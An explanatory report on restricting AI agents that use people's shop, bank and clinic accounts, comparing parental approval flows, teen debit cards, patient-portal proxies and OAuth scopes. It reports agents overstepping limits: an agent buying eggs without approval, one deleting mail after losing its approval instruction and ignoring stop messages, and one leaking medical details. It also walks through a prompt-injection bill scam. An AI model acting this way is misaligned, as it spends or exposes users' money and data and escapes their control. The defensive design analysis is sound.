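# Limited accounts and approval flows for delegating to AI agents

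## What a person hands over when an AI agent uses their accounts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as ordering goods, paying bills or sending messages. To do this, it usually has to use accounts that shops, banks and clinics designed for one human user. With most of these accounts, anyone who has the login can do everything the account allows. Limited accounts and approval flows can restrict what the agent does. A limited account allows only some of the full account's actions, and an approval flow holds a proposed action until an authorized person accepts or refuses it. Both predate AI agents, and parents, carers and company treasurers have used them for years.

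Estimates of how many people use AI agents vary with what a survey counts as an agent. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported from a survey of 7,675 people that 8% of US adults used agentic AI. Five weeks later Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reported that 68% of 2,026 adults surveyed by the fraud-prevention company SEON used an agent for a personal task at least weekly. Adoption does not grow eightfold in five weeks, so the respondents must have understood "agent" differently, and the higher figure probably includes a good deal of ordinary chatbot use.

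The survey results are more consistent about money. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had asked for. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment credentials. With an ordinary shop login, they can't allow the first without also allowing the second.

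### One household, three jobs

Suppose a householder gives an AI agent running in their laptop's browser three jobs: buy up to $150 of groceries a week, pay the electricity bill when it arrives by email, and move a medical appointment. The householder is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The grocer, bank, mail provider and clinic are the services, the businesses whose systems the agent uses. The quickest way to start is to give the agent all four passwords. A password is a credential, meaning data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission.

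The jobs themselves need rather little. The passwords typically carry a great deal more.

| Job | What the job needs | What the passwords also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Buy groceries | Order food to the home address, up to $150 a week | Spend any sum on any saved card, ship to a new address, read past orders |
| Pay the electricity bill | Read one company's bills; pay that company what it is owed | Pay other people from the bank account, read every statement, read and send all mail |
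| Move an appointment | See free times and change one booking | Read test results, write to the doctor, cancel other visits |

The middle column shows roughly the permissions an agent would have under least privilege, the rule that an actor should hold only the permissions its task needs. The mailbox is the most troublesome item in the right-hand column because many services email password-reset links, so an agent that can read the mail may be able to get into accounts the householder never mentioned. Some services add their own check, such as sending a code to the account holder's phone before a first payment to a new payee, but few do so for everything in the column.

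In 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The search required logins for grocery services, and Fowler writes in his column, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he did not think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator bought a dozen eggs for a total of $31. In a statement that the NZ Herald printed with the column, OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. A login that could search and fill a basket but not check out would have prevented the purchase, while a weekly cap of $150 would not have.

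An agent with access to a person's accounts can leak information as well as spend money. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of what web agents disclose, included a small test of three commercial agents on ten shopping requests that contained a lot of personal background. Brave's agent and OpenAI's Atlas typed short queries such as "glucose test strips bulk". In several cases, Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of the user's conversation, including trauma history, medication and details of an employer, into other companies' search boxes. Ten requests are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent can enter what it has just read in a clinic's portal into a grocer's search field, which a spending limit would not prevent.

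### Impersonation and delegation

When the agent signs in with the householder's password, it is impersonating the householder, and the service can't tell them apart. Delegation means giving the agent its own limited authority, so that the service can distinguish it from the householder. The difference depends on two steps that consumer accounts tend to combine: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that request is allowed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the security literature, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request. An account on the grocer's website normally has one user with one set of powers, so a correct password establishes both who is asking and what they are allowed to do.

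Current products let agents impersonate their users. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, announced on July 30 that Google's agent Spark could use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, at first in the United States. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, an agent working in the user's own browser can reach every site the user can, including sites where the user is already signed in. With permission, Google's password manager can sign the agent in to other sites without showing the model the password. This keeps the password from leaking but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account, because once the page has loaded, the agent has the same session the user would have.

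The grocer might still be able to detect the agent from its behavior. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on it, with 1,000 runs for each agent. Many agents use an ordinary Chromium browser, and some run on the user's own machine and home connection, so a site can't reliably identify them by browser name or network address. A commercial bot detector from the internet company Cloudflare detected one of the seven. A classifier that also used typing, scrolling and mouse movement detected all seven. Some agents paste text where people type, or jump to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The researchers warn that later agents may behave more like people. Even perfect detection would not show the grocer whether the householder had sent the agent, or with what limit.

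*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a delegated identity as a verifiable grant of authority that traces back to a person or organization, and whose scope can only narrow as one agent passes work to another. The most familiar form is an access token, a credential that a service issues for stated purposes. The paper cites a figure that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right. The others run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from human staff.

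The two arrangements also differ in revocation, which means withdrawing authority already given so that later actions are refused. With a shared password, the householder revokes access by changing the password. Help Net Security's *People know password reuse is risky but keep doing it anyway* reports that 44% of Gen Z respondents had changed a streaming password to cut off a friend or relative after a conflict. Changing the password also locks out a spouse who orders from the same grocery account, and it may leave existing sessions open if the service does not end them. It cannot stop the agent from paying while still letting it browse. With delegation, the service cancels the agent's own credential and everyone else keeps their access.

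### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced rule

A householder who has shared the passwords can still write "never spend more than $150 a week" into the agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but it treats the instruction as one piece of text among others in its context, and the instruction can drop out of that context or come to have less influence on what the model does.

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began clearing old mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and then wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long working history to fit the model's limits, and, in Yue's words as quoted by Simon Willison, "it lost my original instruction". The agent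 continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported the episode as an embarrassment for a safety researcher. The failure happened without any attack on the system, because the approval requirement existed only as an instruction to the agent and the mail service had no rule to enforce it.

The other route is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a page or message and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. SQL injection is an older attack in which a hacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it with queries that mark the typed text as data, so the database never executes it. A language model has no built-in equivalent. It predicts the next token,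 or fragment of text, from all the text before it, whether that came from the user or a stranger. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions and can label outside text as data, but these measures reduce the risk without removing it.

Planted text can turn an agent that holds a bank password into a confused deputy, a program with legitimate power that someone else tricks into using it for them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this exactly. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when U lacks (o, r), D holds it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence. In the classic case, the deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write files in a protected directory. A user told it to write some output to the system's billing file, which the user had no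 power to overwrite, and the compiler overwrote it.

Suppose a householder's AI assistant holds their bank password. A fraudster emails a copy of an electricity bill with a line in white text, invisible to a person, saying that the company has changed banks and that assistants should pay the new account today. The fraudster has no right to move the householder's money, but the assistant does because it holds the password, and it pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The bank receives a correct login and a well-formed payment.

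David C advises relying on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The article also commends a rule that a model handling text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, this rule would stop the household's second job, since the bill comes by email and the sender of an email has no right to pay out of the account. The household can avoid this problem by fixing the payee at the bank beforehand. The email can then influence only the amount, which a cap set at the bank also limits. If the bank enforces both rules, it will refuse the fraudster's payment regardless of what the assistant has read or forgotten.

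Instructions to the agent are still useful because services can enforce only what they can check. A grocer that caps the weekly total at $150 has no way to know that the customer wanted ripe avocados. An agent can stay within the cap and still waste all the money.

### Six questions to put to any arrangement

A person can use the same six questions to judge any way of sharing access to an account, whether with a teenager, a bookkeeper or an AI agent.

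1. What is the most the agent can do? The worst case matters here, since David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of whatever tools the model has. The answer can change with the settings of a single product. In the user's own browser Spark starts with every open login; in Google's remote browser it has to stop at a sign-in page until the user takes over.

2. Who enforces that limit? It may be the model, the agent's maker, the browser or the service. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that a desktop computer offers no good way to allow everything except the bank and the password manager, and suggests that browsers could enforce such boundaries site by site. That would keep the assistant out of the bank. Holding it to one payee inside the bank takes the bank's cooperation.

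3. What needs approval? Google says that its agent may hand the task back for final payment, and aims to ask before it sends messages, submits forms or opens highly sensitive health or financial sites. People want this kind of step: in Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 45% of 4,073 US adults said that approving each action beforehand would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions. But Operator was also supposed to ask before it bought the eggs. An approval that the agent's own software must remember to request is weaker than one that the service insists on.

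4. How fast can the principal withdraw authority, and how precisely? Pressing "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends Spark's browsing there, but Google notes that the agent may then look for another way to continue, possibly in the remote browser. Cancelling the whole task takes a separate command.

5. Do the records tell the agent from the person? Chrome's history marks the sites the agent visited with an icon. The clinic's own log, which is what its staff would consult in a dispute over a cancelled appointment, may show only the patient's login.

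6. Who bears a loss? Google's help page tells users "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", unexpected purchases included, though payment law may divide a particular loss differently.

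## Child accounts and parental approval of purchases

The most familiar limited account in consumer technology is the child account. It is a supervised sub-account, meaning that it sits under a main account and has fewer powers, and the main account's holder can watch, limit and close it. Many also have an approval flow for purchases. Parents face much the same problem as a householder with an AI agent, since a child can press "buy" as easily as an adult but may not realize that coins in a game cost real money.

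### Apple's Ask to Buy

Ask to Buy holds a child's download or purchase until a parent approves it. The parent first creates a Family Sharing group of up to six people, and the child joins it with their own Apple Account. Apple's *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy* says the child should not share this account with anyone.

Under Apple's terms, a parent or legal guardian can use Ask to Buy for a family member under 18. It is on by default for children under 13 or the equivalent age in their country, which Apple sets at 14, 15 or 16 in much of Europe and at 18 in Brazil. Texas law is stricter, so for accounts created there since June 4, 2026, Apple keeps Ask to Buy on for everyone under 18, and parents can't turn it off.

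A request goes through five steps:

1. The child tries to download an app, buy something inside an app, or download an app that another family member has shared. Free apps count too.
2. The family organizer, and any other adult named as a parent or guardian, gets a message on their own iPhone, iPad, Mac or Apple Watch. Opening it brings up the item's App Store page with an Ask to Buy prompt.
3. One of the adults approves or declines. To approve, they sign in to their own Apple Account or use Face ID.
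4. If they approve, the item downloads to the child's device automatically. If they decline, the child gets a notification.
5. If nobody approves within 24 hours, the request lapses and the child has to ask again.

An unanswered request therefore has the same effect as a refusal. The flow also tends to stop purchases when something goes wrong. Apple's *If Ask to Buy isn't working* lists several reasons a request may not appear, such as the parent having silenced notifications or not being in the child's contacts. It is annoying for the child not to get the app in these cases, but the parent isn't charged.

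Updates to an app and repeat downloads of the child's own purchases need no approval. Apple's documents are inconsistent about redemption codes. The main help page exempts them, but according to the troubleshooting page they trigger a request, and the terms exempt most codes but not those for subscriptions. A child is unlikely to look for such a gap, but an AI agent that tries one route after another to finish a task could well find it. A service that copied the flow for agents would therefore need a single, exact list of exemptions.

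Because updates are exempt from approval, a child can also end up with an app rather different from the version the parent approved. In some regions, Apple now notifies the parent when an app changes significantly, for example by adding a feature or moving to a new age rating, and asks for approval again. Parents in Texas can also revoke their consent to an app.

Apple also uses approval requests for things other than purchases. It requires children to ask before they add new contacts, lets them request more screen time, and has announced a similar request for new websites, Ask to Browse, for fall 2026. The clinic and the mail provider in the household example could use the same kind of request, because it doesn't depend on a payment.

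### Family Link and teen debit cards

Family Link is Google's app for managing a child's Google Account. A parent can require approval for all content, only paid content, only in-app purchases, or nothing. These settings apply only to purchases made through Google Play's billing system, so they don't cover payments an app takes another way.

For a free app, the child can send a request to the parent's phone. For a paid app, the parent usually reviews the purchase on the child's device and types their own Google password there. If the family has no shared payment method, the child can instead send a purchase request, which the family manager completes with their own card.

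Typing a password on a child's tablet is reasonable when the parent is sitting next to the child, but it would be a poor way to supervise an AI agent, because software that controls the device might capture the password and gain full access to the parent's account. With Ask to Buy, the parent authenticates on their own device, so the child's device never handles the password. Amazon's Fire tablets also separate approval from the child's device. According to Amazon's *What are Parent Purchase Approvals?*, the parent gets an email or text message with a link to a dashboard for approving or denying the request.

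App stores send each item to a parent for approval, while teen debit cards mostly check amounts and merchants automatically. OnePay's *Managing Banking for Teens* describes fairly typical controls for a US card. The parent can cap single purchases, monthly spending and daily cash withdrawals, freeze the card, and schedule an allowance. The teenager can see the limits but can't change them. When a purchase exceeds a limit, OnePay declines it and tells both parent and teenager why. The parent can also get an alert for each purchase that goes through.

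Limits by type of merchant are less reliable. OnePay's safety mode blocks alcohol, tobacco, gambling, adult entertainment, bars and nightclubs. It relies on merchant category codes, which classify businesses by type in card payments, and OnePay warns that a purchase at a liquor store with a grocery code may go through.

Greenlight, a rival card, lets a parent limit spending at a specific store. *How do I set up a Spend Control for a specific store?* explains that the parent searches for the store, sets money aside for it, and turns off "Pull overages from Spend Anywhere" so that the card declines any purchase there above that amount. *What restrictions can I put on spending?* gives the example of a child who has $5 set aside for Target and tries to spend $6. The extra dollar comes from the child's general balance if the setting is on, and the purchase fails if it is off. A child who runs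 short can ask for more money in the app, and the parent approves or declines the request.

For whole categories such as grocery stores, the overage setting is on by default, and Greenlight's *What are Spend Controls and how do they work?* says these limits "act more as budgeting tools rather than hard limits". If a householder entered $150 for groceries and changed nothing else, the card would keep working for groceries past $150 until the general balance ran out.

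Greenlight offers the same controls for older adults, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt them. The card enforces these controls based on the store and the amount, regardless of the holder's age.

### What one password approved

App stores used to be less careful about asking for approval. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon for billing parents for in-app purchases that children had made without permission. Apple and Google settled, and Amazon lost in court.

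In its case against Apple, announced in January 2014, the FTC alleged that when a parent entered a password, this approved one purchase and let the child make any number of others for 15 minutes. The FTC said Apple didn't tell parents about this window, and that the password screen often didn't explain that entering the password would complete a purchase. Single charges ran from 99 cents to $99.99, and one mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel".

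Google's first in-app purchase system, in 2011, required no password, and children could incur charges by tapping pop-up boxes. In 2012 Google added a password prompt. The FTC (2014) alleged that the prompt gave no information about the charge, and that Google did not disclose that entering the password allowed further charges without it for 30 minutes. Google employees called the resulting refund requests "friendly fraud" and "family fraud".

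Amazon also launched in-app purchases without requiring a password, in November 2011. Within weeks its staff described the situation as a "near house on fire", according to the complaint the FTC (2014) filed in July. In March 2012 Amazon began to require a password for single charges above $20, but children could still make any number of smaller purchases without one. In 2013 it asked for passwords more often, including for a second purchase within five minutes of the first. But entering a password once often allowed purchases for the next hour, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases*, a law firm's summary of the ruling.

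| Company | How long one password left purchases open | What parents were not told | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 15 minutes | That the window existed; often, that the password would complete a purchase | At least $32.5 million, by settlement |
| Google | 30 minutes | That the window existed; anything about the charge | At least $19 million, by settlement |
| Amazon | 15 minutes to an hour | That the window existed | A year-long claims process, by court order, with no fixed total |

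The court found Amazon liable in April 2016. Amazon had argued that customers prefer a seamless experience, which the judge understood as a claim that the lack of a password was a benefit. In its account of the ruling, the FTC stresses the court's answer that a company can offer a streamlined purchase and still obtain informed consent. That November, the judge rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and ordered Amazon to notify parents and reimburse those who filed claims (Fortune, 2016). The FTC (2017) announced in May 2017 that refunds were available, five and a half years after Amazon introduced in-app charges.

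The parents in these cases had often given a real approval. They had looked at a screen, typed a password and meant to allow something. But the approval also covered many later purchases, without any notice to them. At Apple's top price, a child who bought something every ten seconds could have spent about $9,000 in a 15-minute window. Software could buy faster and sustain the pace.

Amazon's $20 threshold failed in a different way, because it applied to each purchase and not to the total. If a grocer asked for approval only above $20, an agent could place eight $19 orders, totaling $152, without the householder hearing about any of them. An approval threshold also needs a cap on the running total.

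An approval can legitimately cover more than one act if the person approving knows it does. The Apple and Google settlements allowed customers to consent to future charges as long as they could withdraw that consent at any time. Apple's current terms still allow further in-app purchases without a password for 15 minutes after the customer enters one, but they now disclose this. The window doesn't apply to customers who have chosen to require a password every time or have turned on Touch ID or Face ID. The disclosure is a modest improvement, since it appears in a long contract and few people will have read the clause.

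Cash App, a US payment app with accounts for teenagers, lets parents restrict a teenager to approved contacts. If the teenager tries to pay someone else, the app pauses the payment and asks the parent to review it. A parent who approves is then prompted to add the payee to a standing list, according to Cash App's *Trust & Safety*. Asking this second question openly is better than a hidden window in which one approval covers later purchases, although a hurried parent may well agree to both requests. For an agent, the choice could be between "this order only" and "orders from this store up to $150 a week until I cancel", with the first as the default.

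### How many families turn supervision on

Few families use parental controls that parents have to find and switch on. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's through its supervision tool, Family Center. The same month, the *Washington Post* reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that only a small share of their parents had adjusted any settings.

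These figures are several years old and concern social media, where no money is at stake, so they may understate how many parents would supervise a debit card. They still suggest that a service can't count on customers to set limits later. Ask to Buy is on by default for young children, which avoids this problem.

Payment cards can make parental supervision part of signing up. A teenager joins Cash App's sponsored accounts by accepting a parent's invitation, and an executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Cash App Adds Financial Literacy Features for Kids* said Cash App had more than 5 million teenage users a month. But a sponsored account may have no spending limit. OnePay's limits, for instance, are off until a parent sets them. An account for an AI agent would be safer if it opened with a low limit that stayed in place until the householder raised it.

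### The household's groceries

The householder in the earlier example wanted an agent to order up to $150 of food a week for delivery to their home. Suppose the grocer offered the agent an account modeled on a child's.

A child account's separate identity carries over well to AI agents, because an agent with its own account would act on the user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. Apple already separates family members' purchases in its receipts, sending one to the buyer and another to the organizer whose card paid. If the grocer's account for the agent showed only the agent's own orders, the agent couldn't read or leak years of the family's shopping history.

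A spending cap can also apply to an agent, in principle without the grocer's help. The householder could set aside $150 for one store on a card like Greenlight's, turn overages off, and give the agent only that card. A monthly limit of $650 would allow about the same spending as $150 a week, but the agent could spend it all on the first day. Topping up the card by $150 each week is closer to the instruction, though unspent money accumulates. After three weeks without an order, the fourth top-up would bring the balance to $600. Greenlight can return leftover money to the parent after each purchase, which would limit the build-up but also block a second small order in the same week.

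The card can restrict the store and the amount, but not the delivery address or the contents of the basket. An agent could spend the whole $150 on gift cards and send them to a stranger. The grocer would have to enforce those limits, for example by fixing the delivery address and not letting the agent buy gift cards.

A request sent to the householder's phone could cover some of what is left. It would need to show the items, the total, the address and the delivery time, and the approval should apply to that basket alone. Groceries are harder than apps in one respect, because an order can change after checkout. The store may replace a missing item, and the price of meat or fruit can depend on its final weight. The grocer could allow a small margin above the approved total and send a new request for anything larger, much as Apple asks again after a significant change to an app. Letting requests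 lapse after 24 hours also makes sense for food, although the groceries would not arrive if the householder ignored the request. All of this assumes that the householder reads the basket before approving it.

The request also has to arrive somewhere the agent can't act on it. Apple lets parents answer on a Mac, which is convenient when the child is using an iPad. But an AI agent with full control of the householder's own laptop might be able to open the request there and press "approve" itself. The password or Face ID check would then be the only barrier, and a password saved on the same laptop would be a weak one. A phone the agent can't access is a better place to answer requests.

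Child accounts rely on age, which is a poor basis for setting an AI agent's permissions. Apple's *Family Sharing & Privacy* explains that the company uses a child's date of birth to determine which services they can have and which controls to suggest. An AI agent has no date of birth, and inventing one could change its permissions at the wrong time. Cash App (2026) turns its accounts for younger children into sponsored accounts at 13 and into full adult accounts at 18, so an agent enrolled as a 17-year-old would gain an adult's powers within a year, without anyone deciding that it had earned them. An age setting also can't specify that the householder wants to let the agent order food but not change the address.

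Child accounts also lack functions that an agent might need. Apple's Ask to Buy accounts can't buy gifts or make donations, and Cash App's accounts for children aged 6 to 12 have no login for the child. Some restrictions would suit a grocery agent, most obviously a block on buying gift cards, but it would be hampered if it couldn't change a delivery slot or report a missing item. If the limited account can't finish the job, the householder will be tempted to give the agent the full password, which would have it impersonating them again.

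The companies wrote their terms for human families. Apple requires anyone using Ask to Buy to be the family member's parent or legal guardian. It also forbids using automated processes to copy or analyze any part of its services, which could rule out an agent that compares products. A grocer would need different terms for software agents. Walmart now has accounts made for agents, while some other services refuse agents altogether.

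Under Apple's terms, when a purchase is charged to the organizer's card, "Family members are acting as agents for the Organizer", and the organizer agrees in advance that their purchases are authorized. "Agents" here has its older legal meaning of people who act on someone else's behalf. The same wording could easily be applied to an AI agent, but the householder would then be accepting every purchase before the agent made it, including purchases they had told it not to make.

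## Proxy access to patient portals

A patient portal is a website or app where people read their medical records, book appointments and write to their doctors. Most commercial portals let an adult patient name a proxy, typically a spouse or adult child, who can use the portal on the patient's behalf. Proxy access resembles delegating to an AI agent more than a child account does, because the account owner is an adult who chooses to hand over authority and can take it back.

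### How a proxy account works

The patient requests proxy access in the portal or on a paper form, and the health system gives the proxy a separate username and password. At some health systems, a proxy who is already a patient there can use their existing login to open the other person's record. The proxy can usually read test results and visit notes, fill in questionnaires before a visit, write to the care team and book appointments.

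*Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* (Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a proxy has a separate login, the patient controls granting and revoking access, clinicians can see whether they are dealing with the patient or the proxy, and the portal logs each person's activity separately. These benefits are lost when a carer uses the patient's password, so researchers have developed software to detect messages written by someone other than the patient, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

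Few portals let patients give a proxy access to only part of the account. *An environmental scan of shared access to patient portals* (Wolff, Kim and colleagues, 2018) covered 20 large US health systems. All of them offered proxy access, but only two let patients give different proxies different privileges. *Shared Access to Adults' Patient Portals* (Wachenheim, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024) reported that most proxies can still see everything in the portal. Developers are working on tags that would let patients withhold sensitive entries, but the researchers did not expect them soon.

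### How many patients have a proxy

*Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. In all six that counted proxy registrations among adults, fewer than 3% of accounts had a proxy, about as low as the uptake of Snapchat's parental supervision. But in two studies, one of people with diabetes and one of patients aged 85 or older, carers had written between 20% and 60% of the messages sent under the patient's login.

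*A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals* (Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues, 2025) studied 16,005 patients aged 65 or older at three US health systems. Proxies were more common among these patients, 10.3% of whom had one, but the share varied widely by type of clinic.

| Type of clinic | Patients with a proxy account | Proxy accounts used at least once | Surveyed carers who signed in with the patient's password |
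|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric medicine | 24.6% | 92% | 23 of 49 |
| Primary care | 5.0% | 26% | 22 of 37 |
| Geriatric oncology | 19.7% | 72% | 3 of 5 |

Of the 91 carers, 48 used the patient's password, 31 used their own login, and 12 used either. Only 15% of the people who received the survey answered it, so these proportions are rough.

The same study tested whether publicity would raise registration. For a year, five clinics displayed posters, handed out brochures and encouraged staff to explain proxy access to patients. Registration didn't rise. About 18 patients a month gained a proxy in the six months before the program, 16 a month during it and 15 a month in the six months afterward. Existing proxies became more active, signing in 6.8 times a month instead of 5.9 and reading more test results and notes, but without a comparison group the researchers couldn't tell whether the program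 was the reason. They had picked health systems strongly committed to involving families, so an ordinary clinic might do worse.

The geriatric clinic had the most proxies. When its staff noticed a carer writing under a patient's login, they warned that the account could be deactivated if this continued. The warnings may have pushed some carers to register, but geriatric patients also need more help than most, and the oncology clinic came fairly close with 19.7%. Despite the warnings, nearly half of the geriatric clinic's surveyed carers were using the patient's password.

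### Why carers use the patient's password

Registering for proxy access can take effort. Wachenheim, Hurwitz and colleagues had 18 people try to give or get it at 17 healthcare organizations. Of their 24 attempts, 15 succeeded, and six of those took more than a day. Some organizations required a paper form, delivered by mail or in person. One woman had to open an account for her husband, who was not a patient there, and the portal checked his identity against credit records. All 18 people belonged to a group that promotes proxy access, so the general public would probably have more trouble.

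Hospital staff sometimes recommend password sharing. For a study published in 2020, the computer scientist Celine Latulipe and colleagues phoned 102 US hospitals, posing as the daughter of an older patient. According to The Rheumatologist, 69 hospitals offered proxy accounts for adult patients, 26 did not, and staff at seven didn't know. Gleason and colleagues reported in their 2022 review that 45% of the staff endorsed sharing the patient's password. Latulipe said this probably breaks the portals' terms of service.

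The lack of partial access deters some patients from registering a proxy. "I was not sure I wanted my kids to see everything," one patient said in *Users’ perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* (Dukhanin, Wolff and colleagues, 2025). Carers complained instead that a proxy account did nothing the patient's own login didn't already do. One preferred using her husband's login because it left her with "no additional account to keep track of".

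Sharing a password also has almost no downside for the carer. The patient gives up privacy, and the doctor may mistake a daughter's account of the symptoms for her mother's. Carers interviewed by Scerpella, Salmi and colleagues (2025) for *Solutions for Increased Adoption of Patient Portal Shared Access* wanted a more convincing reason to stop. They also suggested a design like Netflix's, with one main account, sub-accounts, and detailed controls over who can see what. The researchers concluded that formal proxy access has to be easier than sharing a password.

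That is a hard standard for an AI agent's account to meet. The user may already be logged in to the portal in the browser where the agent runs, so the agent can impersonate them without any setup. However, a company that makes an agent could have it use formal proxy access by default for every customer, whereas each family decides separately whether to register a carer.

### Other people's privacy

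Giving an agent the householder's portal password can also expose other people's records. One carer, who was a proxy for two other people, told Dukhanin and colleagues that switching between them was simple. An agent signed in as that carer could open all three records. A wife who lets her husband read her test results hasn't agreed to let his AI agent read them. Perplexity's Comet pasted medical details into a shop's search box, and an agent that did the same could leak hers too.

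Teenagers' records are especially difficult because a parent may manage the care while the teenager has a right to keep some of it private. According to TechTarget, many US health systems give the teenager an account and the parent a proxy account with a limited view. But those limits don't apply if the parent uses the teenager's login. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* cites an estimate that guardians may be using as many as 76% of adolescents' accounts. Only 0.3% to 10% of adolescents with their own accounts also had a proxy account.

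Confidential information can also pass from parent to teenager. A parent might tell the doctor about their own depression as part of the family history, and the teenager could then read about it in the visit notes. Hiding the teenager's confidential care from the parent would not prevent this. A portal that gave an AI agent access would need to block it from the notes altogether unless its task required them.

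### Moving the household's appointment

If the householder registered the agent as an ordinary proxy so it could move the appointment, the agent could probably read the whole record too. It would also have no credit history to verify.

The portal would need a level of access for scheduling alone. The agent would see the appointment it had to move and the free times, and the portal would block all other requests. An appointment title such as "chemotherapy follow-up" can reveal a diagnosis, so the portal could show the agent only a reference number, the length of the visit and the available times. Software developers call a narrow, named permission like this a scope.

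The agent should not be able to cancel the old appointment before it has secured a new one. A cancelled appointment is harder to undo than an unwanted grocery order, because another patient may take the slot within minutes. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor. The portal could send the proposed time to the householder's phone for approval, then swap the appointments in a single step.

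Scheduling access should also exclude messages, questionnaires and uploaded documents. Doctors may act on what they read there, and some patients use portals to submit legal documents such as instructions for end-of-life care. If the clinic needs a reason for an appointment change, the agent could choose from a short list.

The permission could expire once the appointment is moved. Ordinary proxy access tends to last much longer. In the survey by Gleason and colleagues, 83% of the patients who had granted it had done so at least a year earlier. The householder would also need a way to cancel the agent's access early. As with purchase approvals, they should grant access from a device the agent can't use.

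A portal could offer limited accounts when someone logs in with a shared password. In *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018) proposed that portals ask who is using them after each login. If a carer identified themselves, the portal would encourage them and the patient to set up a proxy account. An AI agent could identify itself in the same way, and the portal could offer the patient a scheduling-only account for it. The researchers acknowledged that the question might seem to condone password sharing. The approach also works only if the carer or agent answers honestly.

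### What clinics and regulators allow

US rules against information blocking restrict healthcare providers and makers of record software from interfering with access to electronic health information. In December 2025, the federal health-technology office, ONC, said in guidance that these rules may apply when a practice interferes with access by agentic AI, according to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Releases New Information Blocking FAQs* (2025). A rule proposed the same month would have gone further by writing "autonomous AI systems" into the definitions of access and use, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

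The government finalized other parts of that proposal in October 2026 but postponed the changes to information blocking, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, had raised concerns about those changes and welcomed the delay. Clinics therefore have guidance that blocking an agent may be a problem, but no new rule defining when it is.

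In November the government also finalized a privacy rule that sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and requires free transfers to personal health apps, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). An agent could use such a transfer to explain a test result. For the appointment, the transfer would give the agent far more information than it needs but would not let it change the booking.

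Some companies are building agents that work for the clinic. Kayser reports that Amazon's Connect Health can now answer patients' calls and handle several requests in one conversation. This could spare the householder a long wait on hold without giving an outside agent access to the portal, though the householder would still have to call. Bruce (2026) reports in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, argues that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

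Hughes (2026) reported in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that, since October 2026, the booking service Zocdoc has let AI agents register, search for doctors, and book or cancel appointments with the patient's consent. Zocdoc said traffic from agents had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Because Zocdoc is not a patient portal, an agent can arrange a visit there without entering the clinic's record system. But if Zocdoc relies only on the agent's statement that the patient has consented, the safeguard is no stronger than Operator's promise to ask before buying eggs. Agents also can't use Zocdoc to book at a clinic that takes bookings only through its own portal.

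## OAuth tokens and their scopes

If a clinic's portal let an agent move appointments and do nothing else, that limited permission would be a scope. Many online services already grant scopes through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. The photo site issues the printing service an access token that covers the pictures for a limited time.

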